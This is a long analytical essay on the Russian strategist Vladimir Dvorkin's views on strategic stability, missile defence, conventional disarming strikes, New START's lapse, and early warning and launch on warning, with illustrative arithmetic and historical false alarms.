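# Vladimir Dvorkin on strategic stability, missile defence and automation in nuclear command

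## Dvorkin's career and the idea of strategic stability

Vladimir Zinovievich Dvorkin, born in Leningrad on 12 January 1936, is a retired Russian major general and missile engineer. For almost four decades he worked at the Defence Ministry's 4th Central Research Institute, which did much of the analysis behind Soviet and later Russian plans for nuclear missiles, and he ran it from 1993 to 2001. Since then he has disputed parts of his own government's account of the nuclear balance. He believes that American missile defences and conventional precision weapons threaten Russia's ability to strike back far less than the government says, and that both countries should give up plans to launch their missiles on a warning alone. These judgments rest on the idea of strategic stability, meaning a nuclear balance in which neither side has an incentive to strike first.

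### Career

After graduating from a naval college in 1958, Dvorkin spent four years as a test engineer at the State Central Naval Range. He took part in the tests of the first Soviet nuclear missile submarines and in the first underwater launches of ballistic missiles, according to *Dvorkin, Vladimir Z*, a profile by the PIR Center, a Moscow institute on whose advisory board he sits. In 1962 he moved to the 4th Central Research Institute, where he stayed until 2001.

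*An Intellectual at the Forefront of Ensuring the Security of the Fatherland* (Strelets, 2023) gives a longer account of his work there. Strelets, a historian in Brest, Belarus, interviewed Dvorkin and admires him without reserve, so the praise needs discounting, but the dates match those in other profiles. According to Strelets, Dvorkin and his team laid the groundwork for the institute's mathematical models. The institute used them to justify research and development plans, drafts of state armament programmes, the mix of weapons in the nuclear forces, and the performance that the military demanded of new missiles. Such planning involves questions such as how many missiles of each type a country must own if enough of them are to survive an attack. Many of the institute's papers from those years are still secret, so outsiders know very little about how the models worked.

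Dvorkin also devised criteria for comparing the two superpowers' strategic forces and advised on four arms control treaties: SALT II (1979), the INF Treaty (1987), START I (1991) and START II (1993). Sources differ on how large his role was. IMEMO's staff biography, *Vladimir Dvorkin*, calls him the leading expert on these treaties for many years, while PIR Center says he took part as an expert and contributed significantly to the Soviet and Russian negotiating positions.

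Dvorkin has worked since 2001 at IMEMO, the Institute of World Economy and International Relations of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He has also chaired the organising committee of the Luxembourg Forum, a non-governmental body of nuclear specialists that grew out of a 2007 conference on preventing nuclear catastrophe. Strelets remarks that Dvorkin had far fewer ways to reach the military leadership in this last stage of his career, and lists several of his disagreements with the authorities, including one over the danger of the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. PIR Center's *Vladimir Dvorkin celebrates his 90th birthday* (2026) still listed him as chief research fellow at IMEMO.

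### The SS-20 and the missile he proposed instead

An episode from the 1970s illustrates how Dvorkin reasons. The Soviet Union had two ageing types of medium-range missile, the R-12 and R-14, at fixed and poorly protected sites. Defence minister Dmitry Ustinov pushed to deploy a replacement quickly and in large numbers. This was the Pioneer, a mobile missile with three warheads that NATO called the SS-20. The first went to Belarus in August 1976, according to RussianSpaceWeb, and by 1986 there were 441 launchers, enough to deliver 1,323 warheads in one salvo. The West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned of the threat in a London speech in October 1977. NATO eventually responded by stationing American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe.

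Dvorkin, then a department head at the institute, thought the deployment plan irrational. As Strelets tells it, he argued for a different mobile missile, the Boyevik, but the leadership chose otherwise. The Boyevik would have carried a single warhead and gradually replaced the R-12s and R-14s. It would have cost much less and, by his reasoning, spared the Soviet Union the American missiles, which endangered its command posts and nuclear sites west of the Urals.

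The story is weakly sourced. Strelets cites a 2019 article that PIR Center lists among Dvorkin's own publications, so this is Dvorkin's account, given some forty years later and retold by an admirer. No one can show that NATO would have held back, though replacing one single-warhead missile with another would at least have given it fewer warheads to count. In his later work, too, Dvorkin tends to judge a weapon by how the other side will respond to it.

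He defended the INF Treaty in the same way. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and Russian critics have long complained that Moscow had to scrap more than twice as many as Washington. Dvorkin (2019), in *Preserving Strategic Stability Amid U.S.-Russian Confrontation*, replies that the Soviet Union gave up quantity for quality. Its own missiles of this class could not reach the United States. The Pershing II, by his account, needed only eight to ten minutes to reach its targets and threatened the hardened command sites in Moscow. (The range that the Americans published, about 1,800 kilometres, fell somewhat short of Moscow from the missile's West German bases; Soviet planners assumed more.)

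In February 2019 the US government announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, Russia responded in kind, and the treaty ended on 2 August of that year. Each had accused the other of cheating. Dvorkin thought the alleged violations were too minor to damage either side's deterrent, and believed that the treaty's Joint Verification Commission could have settled them if any trust had remained.

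### What the two sides agreed in 1990

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev formally agreed on the concept of strategic stability in June 1990, while their negotiators were finishing START I. Dvorkin summarises their definition as "removing incentives for either side to launch a nuclear first strike." Stability in this sense depends on whether a leader in a crisis could gain by striking first, and there is nothing to gain if the other side can still retaliate with a devastating blow. The two sides do not have to trust each other or have equal forces.

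Dvorkin draws three elements from the definition:

- neither side's defences should be able to undermine the other's retaliatory strike;
- each strategic missile should carry fewer warheads;
- nuclear weapons should be able to survive an attack.

Defences matter to strategic stability because a missile defence far too weak to stop a full-scale attack might still stop the few missiles that a victim has left after a first strike. An attacker with such a defence could hope to escape retaliation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited strategic defences for this reason, until the United States left it in 2002. Dvorkin accepts the principle, but he thinks that actual American defences come nowhere near to stopping Russian retaliation.

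To illustrate the point about warheads, suppose that two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on every missile, and that an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be reasonably sure of destroying it. The attack needs 200 warheads, which 20 missiles can carry. If it works, the attacker has used a fifth of its missiles and the victim has lost all 1,000 of its warheads. If each missile carried only one warhead, the same attack would take 200 missiles, and the attacker has only 100. By firing all of them, it could target 50 silos, but it would have no missiles left while the victim still had 50.

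More generally, let each missile carry *m* warheads, let the attacker aim *n* warheads at each silo, and let each of these have an independent chance *p* of destroying it. The number of warheads that the attacker can expect to destroy for each one it spends is then

*m* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / *n*

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 2, the result is 4.8 for ten-warhead missiles and 0.48 for single-warhead ones. When the result is above 1, the attacker destroys more warheads than it uses, which gives a nervous government a reason to strike first. That reason is stronger because its opponent can do the same calculation.

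Real arsenals resembled the first case. The heaviest Soviet ICBM, the silo-based R-36, carried ten warheads, and START I cut the number of these missiles from 308 to 154. This halved their warheads from 3,080 to 1,540 but did not change the exchange ratio for each silo, because each remaining missile still carried ten. START II would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, but it never came into force.

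The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows where to aim. A truck-mounted missile that has left its base, or a submarine on patrol, has no fixed location to target, which is why survivability is listed separately among the three elements. According to Dvorkin, around the time of START I Moscow raised the share of road- and rail-mobile ICBMs in its arsenal, while the United States committed to relying more on its submarines. His Boyevik had combined mobility with a single warhead more than a decade earlier. The recorded reasons for it are its cost and the American response, so it would be a stretch to call it an early application of the 1990 definition.

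### Three kinds of strike

Much of Dvorkin's argument depends on distinguishing three uses of nuclear weapons that people often treat as one. A disarming first strike aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A retaliatory strike comes after the attacker's warheads have landed and uses whatever forces have survived. In a launch on warning, a leader orders the missiles launched after satellites and radars indicate an attack but before the incoming warheads arrive.

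Stability in the 1990 sense means that a disarming first strike is not worth attempting, and Dvorkin attributes this to the prospect of a retaliatory strike. Launch on warning protects missiles in vulnerable silos by firing them before the silos are hit, but it requires a decision within minutes, based on sensor data. Dvorkin thinks a country does not need to decide this way if its mobile missiles would mostly survive a first strike.

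### Why he values treaties

A government has to know what forces it faces to judge whether its retaliatory force is adequate. Dvorkin thinks much of the value of arms control lies in providing this information, though the limits also matter to him. New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for up to eighteen inspections a year, forty-two kinds of required notification about the state and movement of strategic arms, and exchanges of telemetry, the flight data that a missile transmits during a test.

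Dvorkin writes that past experience suggests governments without such information overestimate their opponents and then build more and better weapons at considerable cost. Satellites can count silos and submarines well enough, but they cannot easily show how many warheads a missile carries.

He uses the United States as his example. Under New START, a Trident II submarine missile typically carried four or five warheads, though it had room for perhaps twelve. The Minuteman III, the American ICBM, had carried one since 2014 and could take three. He estimates that loading both types to capacity, known as uploading, would more than double the total number of US strategic warheads. This is consistent with the loadings, since twelve is at least 2.4 times the usual Trident load and three is three times the usual Minuteman load. The estimate assumes that the United States has enough spare warheads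 in storage to fill every place. A Russian planner with no inspectors to send would have to guess where the real figure lay between the two extremes, and would probably guess high.

This was hypothetical in 2019 but is now closer to policy. Congress has paid to reopen launch tubes on Ohio-class submarines and has ordered the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on the Minuteman III, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Two senior defence officials who previewed the administration's nuclear review in August 2026 did not say whether the deployed strategic force would grow. Some analysts want it to. Balzer (2026) argues in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration would be right to upload warheads now.

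### What is left of New START

In 2019 Dvorkin urged the United States and Russia to extend New START by five years and meanwhile to negotiate a further cut, to about 1,000–1,200 warheads and 500–550 delivery vehicles each. They extended the treaty in 2021, but the further cut never happened. The flow of information that he valued stopped well before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

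The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Woolf (2026) points out in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that this left the two countries without any legally binding restriction on their nuclear forces. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the sides discussed a successor. Any such deal produced no successor. In August, Kommersant's *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to prolong the limits and that Washington had refused to hold talks under present conditions.

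Russian officials blame the United States for the lapse. Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva did so in *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Russia did offer to keep the limits, but the offer would have been more credible if Russia had not stopped sharing data three years earlier. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time.

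President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement laid out no steps towards limiting arsenals. The United States and Russia had met three times under President Biden for a separate dialogue on strategic stability before Washington broke it off over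 the invasion of Ukraine.

In 2019 Dvorkin called multilateral nuclear arms control "all but illusory" and thought that the nuclear powers could manage, at most, joint consultations on transparency and restraint. He meant those consultations to run alongside a US-Russian treaty with inspectors and forty-two kinds of notification, but there is no such treaty now.

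## Whether missile defence and precision weapons threaten Russia's retaliation

### The official Russian case

Russian officials argue that a US missile defence too small to stop Russia's whole arsenal might still stop the missiles left after a first strike, which was also the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty. They add that conventional precision weapons might destroy part of the arsenal in that first strike. Now that the treaty has ended, a planner choosing missiles that will serve for decades cannot know how many interceptors those missiles will face.

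In his article *Risky Contradictions*, Dvorkin quotes and disputes warnings by President Putin and Dmitry Rogozin about American missile defence and precision weapons. Putin said in a speech in October 2015, a few months before Dvorkin wrote the article, that the American missile defence in Europe had never been about Iran and was an attempt to destroy the strategic balance. He has also spoken of a disarming strike with long-range conventional weapons "comparable in their effect to nuclear weapons." Rogozin, then deputy prime minister, said in June 2013 that an attack with 3,500 to 4,000 precision weapons would wreck a large country's infrastructure in six hours, and that by American estimates it could destroy 80 to 90 per cent of Russia's nuclear potential. Dvorkin says that no American official has ever described such a plan.

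The Russian foreign policy scholars Karaganov and Suslov made a more careful version of the case, with the Foreign Ministry's support, in *New Understanding and Ways of Strengthening Multilateral Strategic Stability* (2019). They argue that precision weapons, missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and cyberweapons now have strategic effects, which makes a nuclear balance almost impossible to calculate. They worry in particular about precision weapons based near Russia that could reach nuclear sites quickly. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, explains that Moscow therefore wants arms control to cover all strategic weapons, nuclear and conventional, offensive and defensive. Stefanovich, who works at IMEMO, as Dvorkin does, also warns against dismissing other countries' fears as non-existent.

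### What missile defences can stop

Dvorkin accepts that a dense missile defence could intercept one or even several ballistic missiles if they carried only the simplest countermeasures, but says it could do little against hundreds of warheads with good penetration aids, which are decoys and other devices for getting past defences. The main American interceptors try to hit a warhead in space, midway through its flight. There is no air there to slow a light decoy more than a heavy warhead, so both follow the same path, and the defender has to identify the warhead or shoot at every plausible target.

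In a chapter of *Missile Defense* (Arbatov and Dvorkin, eds., 2013), Dvorkin and Pyriev projected the balance for 2020. They estimated that at least 500 Russian warheads would survive a first strike, and that stopping one warhead with penetration aids would take at least ten interceptors. About 100 interceptors would then stop about ten warheads. They wrote that about 450 would get through, although subtraction gives 490. This discrepancy does not affect their conclusion, which depends on the estimate of 500 surviving warheads, and outsiders cannot check that estimate. Dvorkin (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, writes that Russia has always chosen its missile and naval forces so that they could survive a disarming strike. That was certainly the aim, but it does not establish how many warheads would be left.

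Dvorkin also points out that Putin contradicted himself. In September 2015 Putin told a group of officers that forty new missiles could overcome the most advanced defences, but a month later he complained that American defences were upsetting the balance. Dvorkin also draws on his years in procurement. The Russian high command approves the requirements for every new missile, including its ability to penetrate defences, and the armed forces accept the missile only after engineers have tested it against them. The missiles should therefore be able to get through, unless they were wrongly approved. This is a good answer to the claim that defences threaten Russia now, but a weaker one to worries about the future, because acceptance tests show only that a missile can beat the defence its designers expected.

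### When the number of interceptors begins to matter

The United States had 44 ground-based interceptors in 2025, according to Krivolapov's *U.S. Homeland Missile Defense, Great Power Competition, and Arms Control* (2025). Twenty more silos in Alaska are meant for the Next Generation Interceptor, which will not enter service before 2028. Another 20 at Fort Drum, New York, would bring the total to 84 by the end of 2030. Krivolapov supposes that each new interceptor will carry three kill vehicles, the part that collides with the warhead, and adds about 100 ship-launched SM-3 Block IIA interceptors, for a total of roughly 350 kill vehicles.

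This favours the defence, because the SM-3's one reported success against an ICBM-class target, in November 2020, involved a single warhead and no decoys, and the ships would have to be in the right parts of the ocean. Krivolapov compares these interceptors with 1,512 Russian warheads, 872 on ICBMs and 640 on submarine missiles.

A simple calculation, which is not Dvorkin's, illustrates roughly when defences begin to matter. Suppose the defender fires four interceptors at each warhead, the upper figure Krivolapov cites, and destroys every warhead it fires at. If *W* warheads survive the first strike and the defender has *N* interceptors, *W* − *N*/4 warheads get through, or none if the result is negative.

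| Interceptors | Warheads they can engage | Arriving if 100 survive | Arriving if 500 survive | Arriving if 1,000 survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 (2025) | 11 | 89 | 489 | 989 |
| 352 (Krivolapov's projection) | 88 | 12 | 412 | 912 |
| 1,000 (hypothetical) | 250 | 0 | 250 | 750 |

Rogozin's estimate can go into the same formula. If a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of the 1,512 warheads, about 151 would remain. Of these, 140 would get past the 44 interceptors, 63 would get past the projected 352, and none would get past 1,000. At Dvorkin's rate of ten interceptors per warhead, 51 would get past even 1,000.

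The official argument is arithmetically correct only if the first strike succeeds almost completely and the defence is far larger than it is now. Even 63 warheads could destroy dozens of American cities. The defence would give a leader a reason to strike first only if that leader considered such losses bearable.

### Golden Dome

Dvorkin wrote most of this when the United States had no plan for a defence on that scale. He used the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) as evidence. President Reagan started that programme in 1983 to stop a massive Soviet attack, but it never produced a working defence. In January 2025 President Trump launched a programme, now called Golden Dome, that revives parts of the idea. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), its most contentious element is a fleet of satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while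 their engines were still burning.

Such interceptors would avoid the problem that Dvorkin relies on, because a missile that is still boosting has not released its warheads or decoys. A single hit could therefore destroy ten warheads. But the satellites circle the Earth, and at any moment most of them are too far away to reach a missile in the few minutes before its engines stop. For this reason, the programme might need thousands of interceptors in orbit, as Scoles reports in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. None of that constellation exists yet. Trump's first administration considered the same idea in 2019 and dropped it by 2020. Krivolapov attributes this to cost, vulnerability to anti-satellite weapons, and poor performance against several missiles launched from one area.

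Russian engineers have also prepared for missile defence. Dvorkin (2016), in *Hypersonic Threats*, writes that the Topol-M, Yars and Bulava missiles can fly lower trajectories to avoid interceptors like those of Brilliant Pebbles, a Strategic Defense Initiative project for hundreds of small armed satellites. Flying lower reduces the missiles' range and payload.

Golden Dome's first phase has a much narrower aim than shielding the United States from Russia. It is meant to deter an attack on the American leadership and a limited attack by a rogue state, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*. Waterman's *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (2026) gives an expected price of $1 trillion and reports doubts that a later president would keep paying. For now, the work continues with money the government has already committed, according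 to the programme's deputy director in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

None of this yet threatens the retaliation that Dvorkin describes. Engaging 500 warheads with four interceptors each would take 2,000 ground-based interceptors, about 45 times as many as the United States had in 2025. A large constellation of interceptors in orbit would change the calculation, and Dvorkin's 2013 figures are not enough to determine whether Russia could still retaliate as he describes.

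Krivolapov agrees that the planned ground- and sea-based defences could not stop a massive Russian strike, but he thinks they could be dangerous in a crisis, when leaders act on hurried and sometimes mistaken estimates. A country that expected the defences to stop a small attack might abandon it, or might wait and prepare a larger one. In his view, missile defence stabilises a crisis only if the defender trusts it to keep damage acceptable while the attacker remains sure its missiles would get through, two conditions that are hard to meet together.

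According to a summary of their 2013 book, Arbatov and Dvorkin found that unilateral missile defence deployments worsen tensions and damage arms limitation. They wanted the two governments to discuss which kinds of defence were stabilising and encourage those, instead of relying on the usual strict limits. The European system might be one of the stabilising kinds. Dvorkin thought it could still be useful after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, because the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles.

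### A disarming strike without nuclear weapons

To assess whether conventional missiles could destroy enough of Russia's forces to make the defences matter, Dvorkin relies on calculations that three Russian specialists published in a military weekly in October 2015. They assumed that cruise missiles were 95 per cent reliable and that Russia did nothing to stop them. Under those assumptions, destroying one silo would take 14 missiles if half of them landed within five metres of the aim point, and 35 if that radius, the circular error probable (CEP), was eight metres.

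The large difference has a simple explanation. Suppose that a missile destroys a silo only if it lands within *r* metres of it. The chance that one missile succeeds is then

*s* = 0.95 × (1 − 2^(−(*r*/CEP)²))

and the chance that at least one of *n* missiles succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With *r* = 2.9 metres and a required chance of 95 per cent, the formula gives 14 missiles at a CEP of five metres and 35 at eight. These two inputs are a reconstruction, chosen because they reproduce the published figures. The same inputs give only five missiles at a CEP of three metres.

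In 2016 Dvorkin put the American stock at more than 4,000 air- and sea-launched cruise missiles, so Rogozin's attack would have used nearly all of it. Four thousand missiles would be enough for about 114 silos at 35 missiles each, or about 285 at 14 each. Dvorkin speaks of several hundred targets, so the stock falls well short if each silo requires 35 missiles but comes close if each requires 14, and better guidance would close the gap. The missile count is therefore the less persuasive part of his case.

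His practical objections are stronger. Many Russian missile bases lie beyond the range of cruise missiles. Air defences could shoot down some of the missiles fired at the others, and jamming satellite navigation would throw more off course. The United States would need a long time to assemble such a force and could hardly hide it, so Russia could put its nuclear forces on alert, move its mobile launchers and send submarines to sea. After attacking, the United States would have used up its conventional missiles and would still face nuclear retaliation.

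Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, would leave less time to react. Dvorkin doubted that the United States would ever buy enough of them, given their cost. The American test results available to him were unimpressive. Controllers lost contact with the HTV-2 glider about nine minutes into its second flight, and the X-51A cruise missile fully succeeded only on its fourth attempt. That evidence is a decade old, and Stefanovich thinks the United States may eventually have significantly more hypersonic weapons than Russia.

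Dvorkin's argument has a further difficulty. He writes that Washington apparently wants hypersonic weapons for especially dangerous targets that can relocate quickly, and that a small number would be enough. A truck-mounted ICBM is such a target. Krivolapov describes a planned layer of American satellites to track mobile launchers so that US forces could attack them before they fired. If the satellites could follow most of Russia's mobile launchers continuously, the United States would need far fewer weapons than it would against silos. Nobody has shown that they can, and submarines at sea would remain hidden from them. Still, mobile missiles are the main reason Dvorkin gives for thinking that Russia can absorb a first strike, so better tracking would weaken his case more than extra cruise missiles would.

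Some Russian experts fear a smaller hypersonic attack aimed only at the leadership in and around Moscow. Dvorkin compares this to the Soviet fear that an American space shuttle might suddenly descend on the capital with a nuclear weapon. Killing the leaders would leave Russia's nuclear weapons without central supervision, which could be disastrous for the attacker too. Some of the command centres could also withstand even nuclear strikes.

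### Space weapons

Dvorkin thinks weapons in space have a limited effect on strategic stability, because even the space-based defence planned under SDI could not have protected the United States from retaliation. Yet in *Clear the Nuclear Landscape of Impediments to Weapons Control* (2021), he lists unregulated activity in space among the factors that make nuclear conflict more likely. The two positions are compatible. Satellites gather intelligence and carry orders for both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on them could start or widen a war even if it did nothing to Russia's missiles.

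In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. Dvorkin criticises the draft because it left out weapons on land, at sea and in the air that can hit satellites. An attacker might not need to hit them at all, since disabling their control centres on the ground would be enough. Verifying a full treaty would be extremely difficult, so he suggests starting with a code of conduct for both governments and private organisations. It would prohibit:

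- developing, testing or launching space weapons meant to destroy spacecraft or objects on land, at sea or in the air;
- developing or testing weapons on land, at sea or in the air that are meant to destroy objects in space;
- interfering with the ground and sea stations that control satellites or relay their data.

Under Dvorkin's proposed code of conduct, countries could still agree to use a missile defence interceptor against a dangerous object in low orbit. He models the code on the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles, a set of voluntary commitments to which 131 countries had subscribed by his count. His code would be hard to reconcile with Golden Dome, since an interceptor able to ram a rising missile could probably ram a satellite.

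### Nuclear cruise missiles, Poseidon and Burevestnik

Dvorkin applies the same test to Russia's own weapons and argues that nuclear cruise missiles would add nothing to a retaliatory strike, because they would reach targets that ballistic missiles had already hit. If they were launched before the ballistic missiles in a first strike, they would reveal the attack. An opponent also cannot tell whether an approaching cruise missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. He proposes that all nuclear-armed states give up the nuclear versions, beginning with voluntary transparency measures because verification is not yet possible.

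He is just as doubtful about two of the new weapons that Putin has promoted. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a very large nuclear warhead, and in 2021 Russia planned to put 32 on four submarines. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile of practically unlimited range. Dvorkin sees no realistic scenario in which either would add to Russia's ability to retaliate, since its existing forces guarantee retaliation. Both would complicate a successor to New START, because the United States has nothing similar to trade for them.

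The best argument for these weapons is that they would preserve Russia's ability to retaliate if missile defences improved. If the United States one day built a system that could reliably stop ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers, an underwater weapon might be the only one that could still get through. Stefanovich says that unlimited American missile defence prompted Russia to develop its new delivery vehicles. Karaganov and Suslov went further in 2019, writing that the newest weapons guaranteed Russia's retaliation for 10 to 15 years, whatever the United States built, so Russia could stay out of an arms race. Their claim is hard to reconcile with Russia's official complaint that American missile defence threatens its ability to retaliate.

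Dvorkin replies that such a defence would take decades to build, by which time Poseidon would be obsolete. He suspects that Russians talk about the threat mainly to win money for the arms industry. He advises freezing Poseidon if it blocks a new treaty, and keeping the designs in case an unforeseen need arises. Golden Dome has made Poseidon look less far-fetched as a hedge against missile defence than it did in 2021. But slow progress towards interceptors in orbit supports his view that such a defence would take decades, and keeping the designs during a freeze would itself provide some insurance.

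Russia did not freeze either weapon, and in October 2025 Putin announced tests of both. His chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, reported that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about fifteen hours, and Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon, which then started its reactor. Even after successful tests, the weapons are still some way from deployment, and the tests do not resolve Dvorkin's objection, which is mainly about what the weapons are for.

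### How far the arsenals could shrink

Dvorkin thinks Russia's ability to retaliate is secure, so he believes Russia and the United States could both manage with fewer nuclear weapons. In 2019 he proposed limiting each country to 1,000–1,200 warheads and 500–550 delivery vehicles, which is 23 to 35 per cent fewer warheads and 21 to 29 per cent fewer delivery vehicles than New START allowed. He expected the cut to preserve the balance and save a good deal of money.

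Moscow had refused to go below the New START limit, partly because of the scale of the American missile defence programme. Applying the cuts to the earlier calculation helps explain the refusal. Dvorkin's 2013 estimate of 500 surviving warheads is about a third of the 1,550 that the treaty allowed. If the same share of 1,000 warheads survived, Russia would have about 320. The 352 interceptors that Krivolapov projects would still let more than 230 through, but 1,000 interceptors would let through only about 70. The comparison is rough, since the American arsenal might destroy a smaller share if it had also shrunk.

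Dvorkin's cuts look safe against the defences he had in mind, but much less safe if Golden Dome is built in full. Karaganov and Suslov advised against any new agreements to limit nuclear weapons. Krivolapov sees more room for parallel, unilateral restraint, and suggests that rules could in theory cover the number and location of homeland interceptors and include a moratorium on placing interceptors in orbit. Such limits would make Dvorkin's cuts much easier to justify in Moscow.

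## Early warning and the case against launch on warning

Dvorkin believes that enough of Russia's mobile missiles and submarines would survive a first strike, so he sees no reason for Russia to fire before the attacker's warheads land. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) urged the American and Russian presidents to give up launch on warning together. A month later, in *How to Avert a Nuclear War*, Cartwright and Dvorkin (2015) made the same case to American readers. James Cartwright is a retired Marine general who once headed US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces.

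### From a missile launch to a decision

A Russian launch on warning would rely on two sets of sensors. Satellites detect the heat of rising missiles, which shows where the missiles came from and roughly how many there are. The satellites that Russia had until 2014 could not show where the missiles were heading. Russia needs the radars along its borders to track the warheads so that computers can calculate their trajectories and likely targets. According to Dvorkin, Russia's leaders would wait for the radar data before deciding whether to launch.

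Alexei Arbatov, who heads the IMEMO centre where Dvorkin works, writes in the Russian International Affairs Council's *Nuclear Doctrine and Strategic Stability* that satellites detect a launch within a minute and a half and radars confirm the attack after 10 to 15 minutes. Subtracting these times from the flight times gives the minutes remaining before impact.

| American missile | Flight time | Left after satellite detection | Left after radar confirmation |
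|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III, from a silo | about 30 | about 28 | 15–20 |
| Trident II, from a submarine | about 20 | about 18 | 5–10 |

Within the minutes in the last column, officers have to check the data and brief the president, the president has to decide, and the order has to reach the crews in time for the missiles to escape the attack. Ryabikhin (2019) explains in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the order also needs codes from at least two of the three portable terminals held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Cartwright and Dvorkin estimated that Russian leaders would have just 10 minutes to respond to a missile fired from the Norwegian Sea. They thought American leaders could expect about twice as long.

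The radars detect an ICBM late because the curve of the Earth hides it. At the top of its arc the missile is about 1,200 kilometres up, where a ground radar can detect it from no more than about 3,600 kilometres away. The American missile fields are over 6,000 kilometres from the radars in northern Russia, so a missile must fly for roughly ten minutes before they can detect it. Ryabikhin, who also works at IMEMO, says that satellites pinpoint a launch only about a minute before the radars do, which is hard to believe of an ICBM but might be true of a submarine missile fired close to the coast.

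### The satellites Russia lost

In 2014 Russia lost the two satellites that monitored the United States for missile launches and a third that monitored the oceans. It launched the first replacement in November 2015, so for about a year it had only radars for early warning.

In March 2015 Dvorkin played down the loss, arguing that the leadership would have waited for the radars anyway. Russia was also adding Voronezh radars, which crews can set up quickly from factory-made sections. In April, however, he and Cartwright wrote that the loss raised doubts about whether Russia could launch on warning at all, and that waiting for the radars left less time to decide and made a mistaken launch more likely.

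The two articles emphasise different points, and both are sound. The satellites never supplied enough information to justify a launch, but they gave officers several more minutes to prepare and an independent check on the radars. A natural effect that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same time.

The radar network has grown since then. Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Its *Early warning* page lists eleven working Voronezh radars at eight sites, along with four older radars. The radars are large, fixed targets, and in May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged the station at Armavir in southern Russia.

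It is unclear how many of the new satellites, called Tundra, still work. Russia planned ten and has launched six. In March 2025 Podvig counted three in operation, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025). In December he thought only one still worked, according to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025). A few days later, in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), he conceded that he might have "jumped the gun."

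Podvig had looked for regular orbit corrections because their absence had been a good sign that an older satellite had failed. Colleagues pointed out that four of the new satellites had stayed close to their usual positions. Since September 2025 all four had drifted west together, which looked like a planned manoeuvre, and their radio signals seemed normal. Podvig expected the satellites' status to become clear within months, but in early December 2026 Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* listed no later post on them. If all four work, they can probably watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the full set of ten.

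### Dvorkin's argument

His case against launch on warning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Warning data can be wrong, although errors are rare.
2. Leaders are more likely to misjudge a warning in a crisis, under stress and with only minutes to decide.
3. Enough mobile ICBMs and submarines would survive an attack to retaliate afterwards.
4. Launch on warning therefore adds risk without adding deterrence.

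The best-known Soviet false alarm supports the first premise. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellite warning system, then about a year old, signalled a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and the radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm. The satellites were aimed towards the edge of the Earth so that a missile would stand out against dark space, and that night the Sun, the clouds and a satellite happened to line up.

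It is harder to say how close the Soviet Union came to firing. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors could consult the radars. In the title of a 2022 post, Podvig answers the question of whether Petrov saved the world with "It's complicated." Dvorkin thinks no sensible leader would launch in response to one missile or a handful, so an alarm like Petrov's is not the kind he fears most.

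A false alarm that looks like a full-scale attack is worse, and the United States had one in November 1979. A training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet strike. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The people on duty caught the mistake in both cases, but nobody can be sure they always will.

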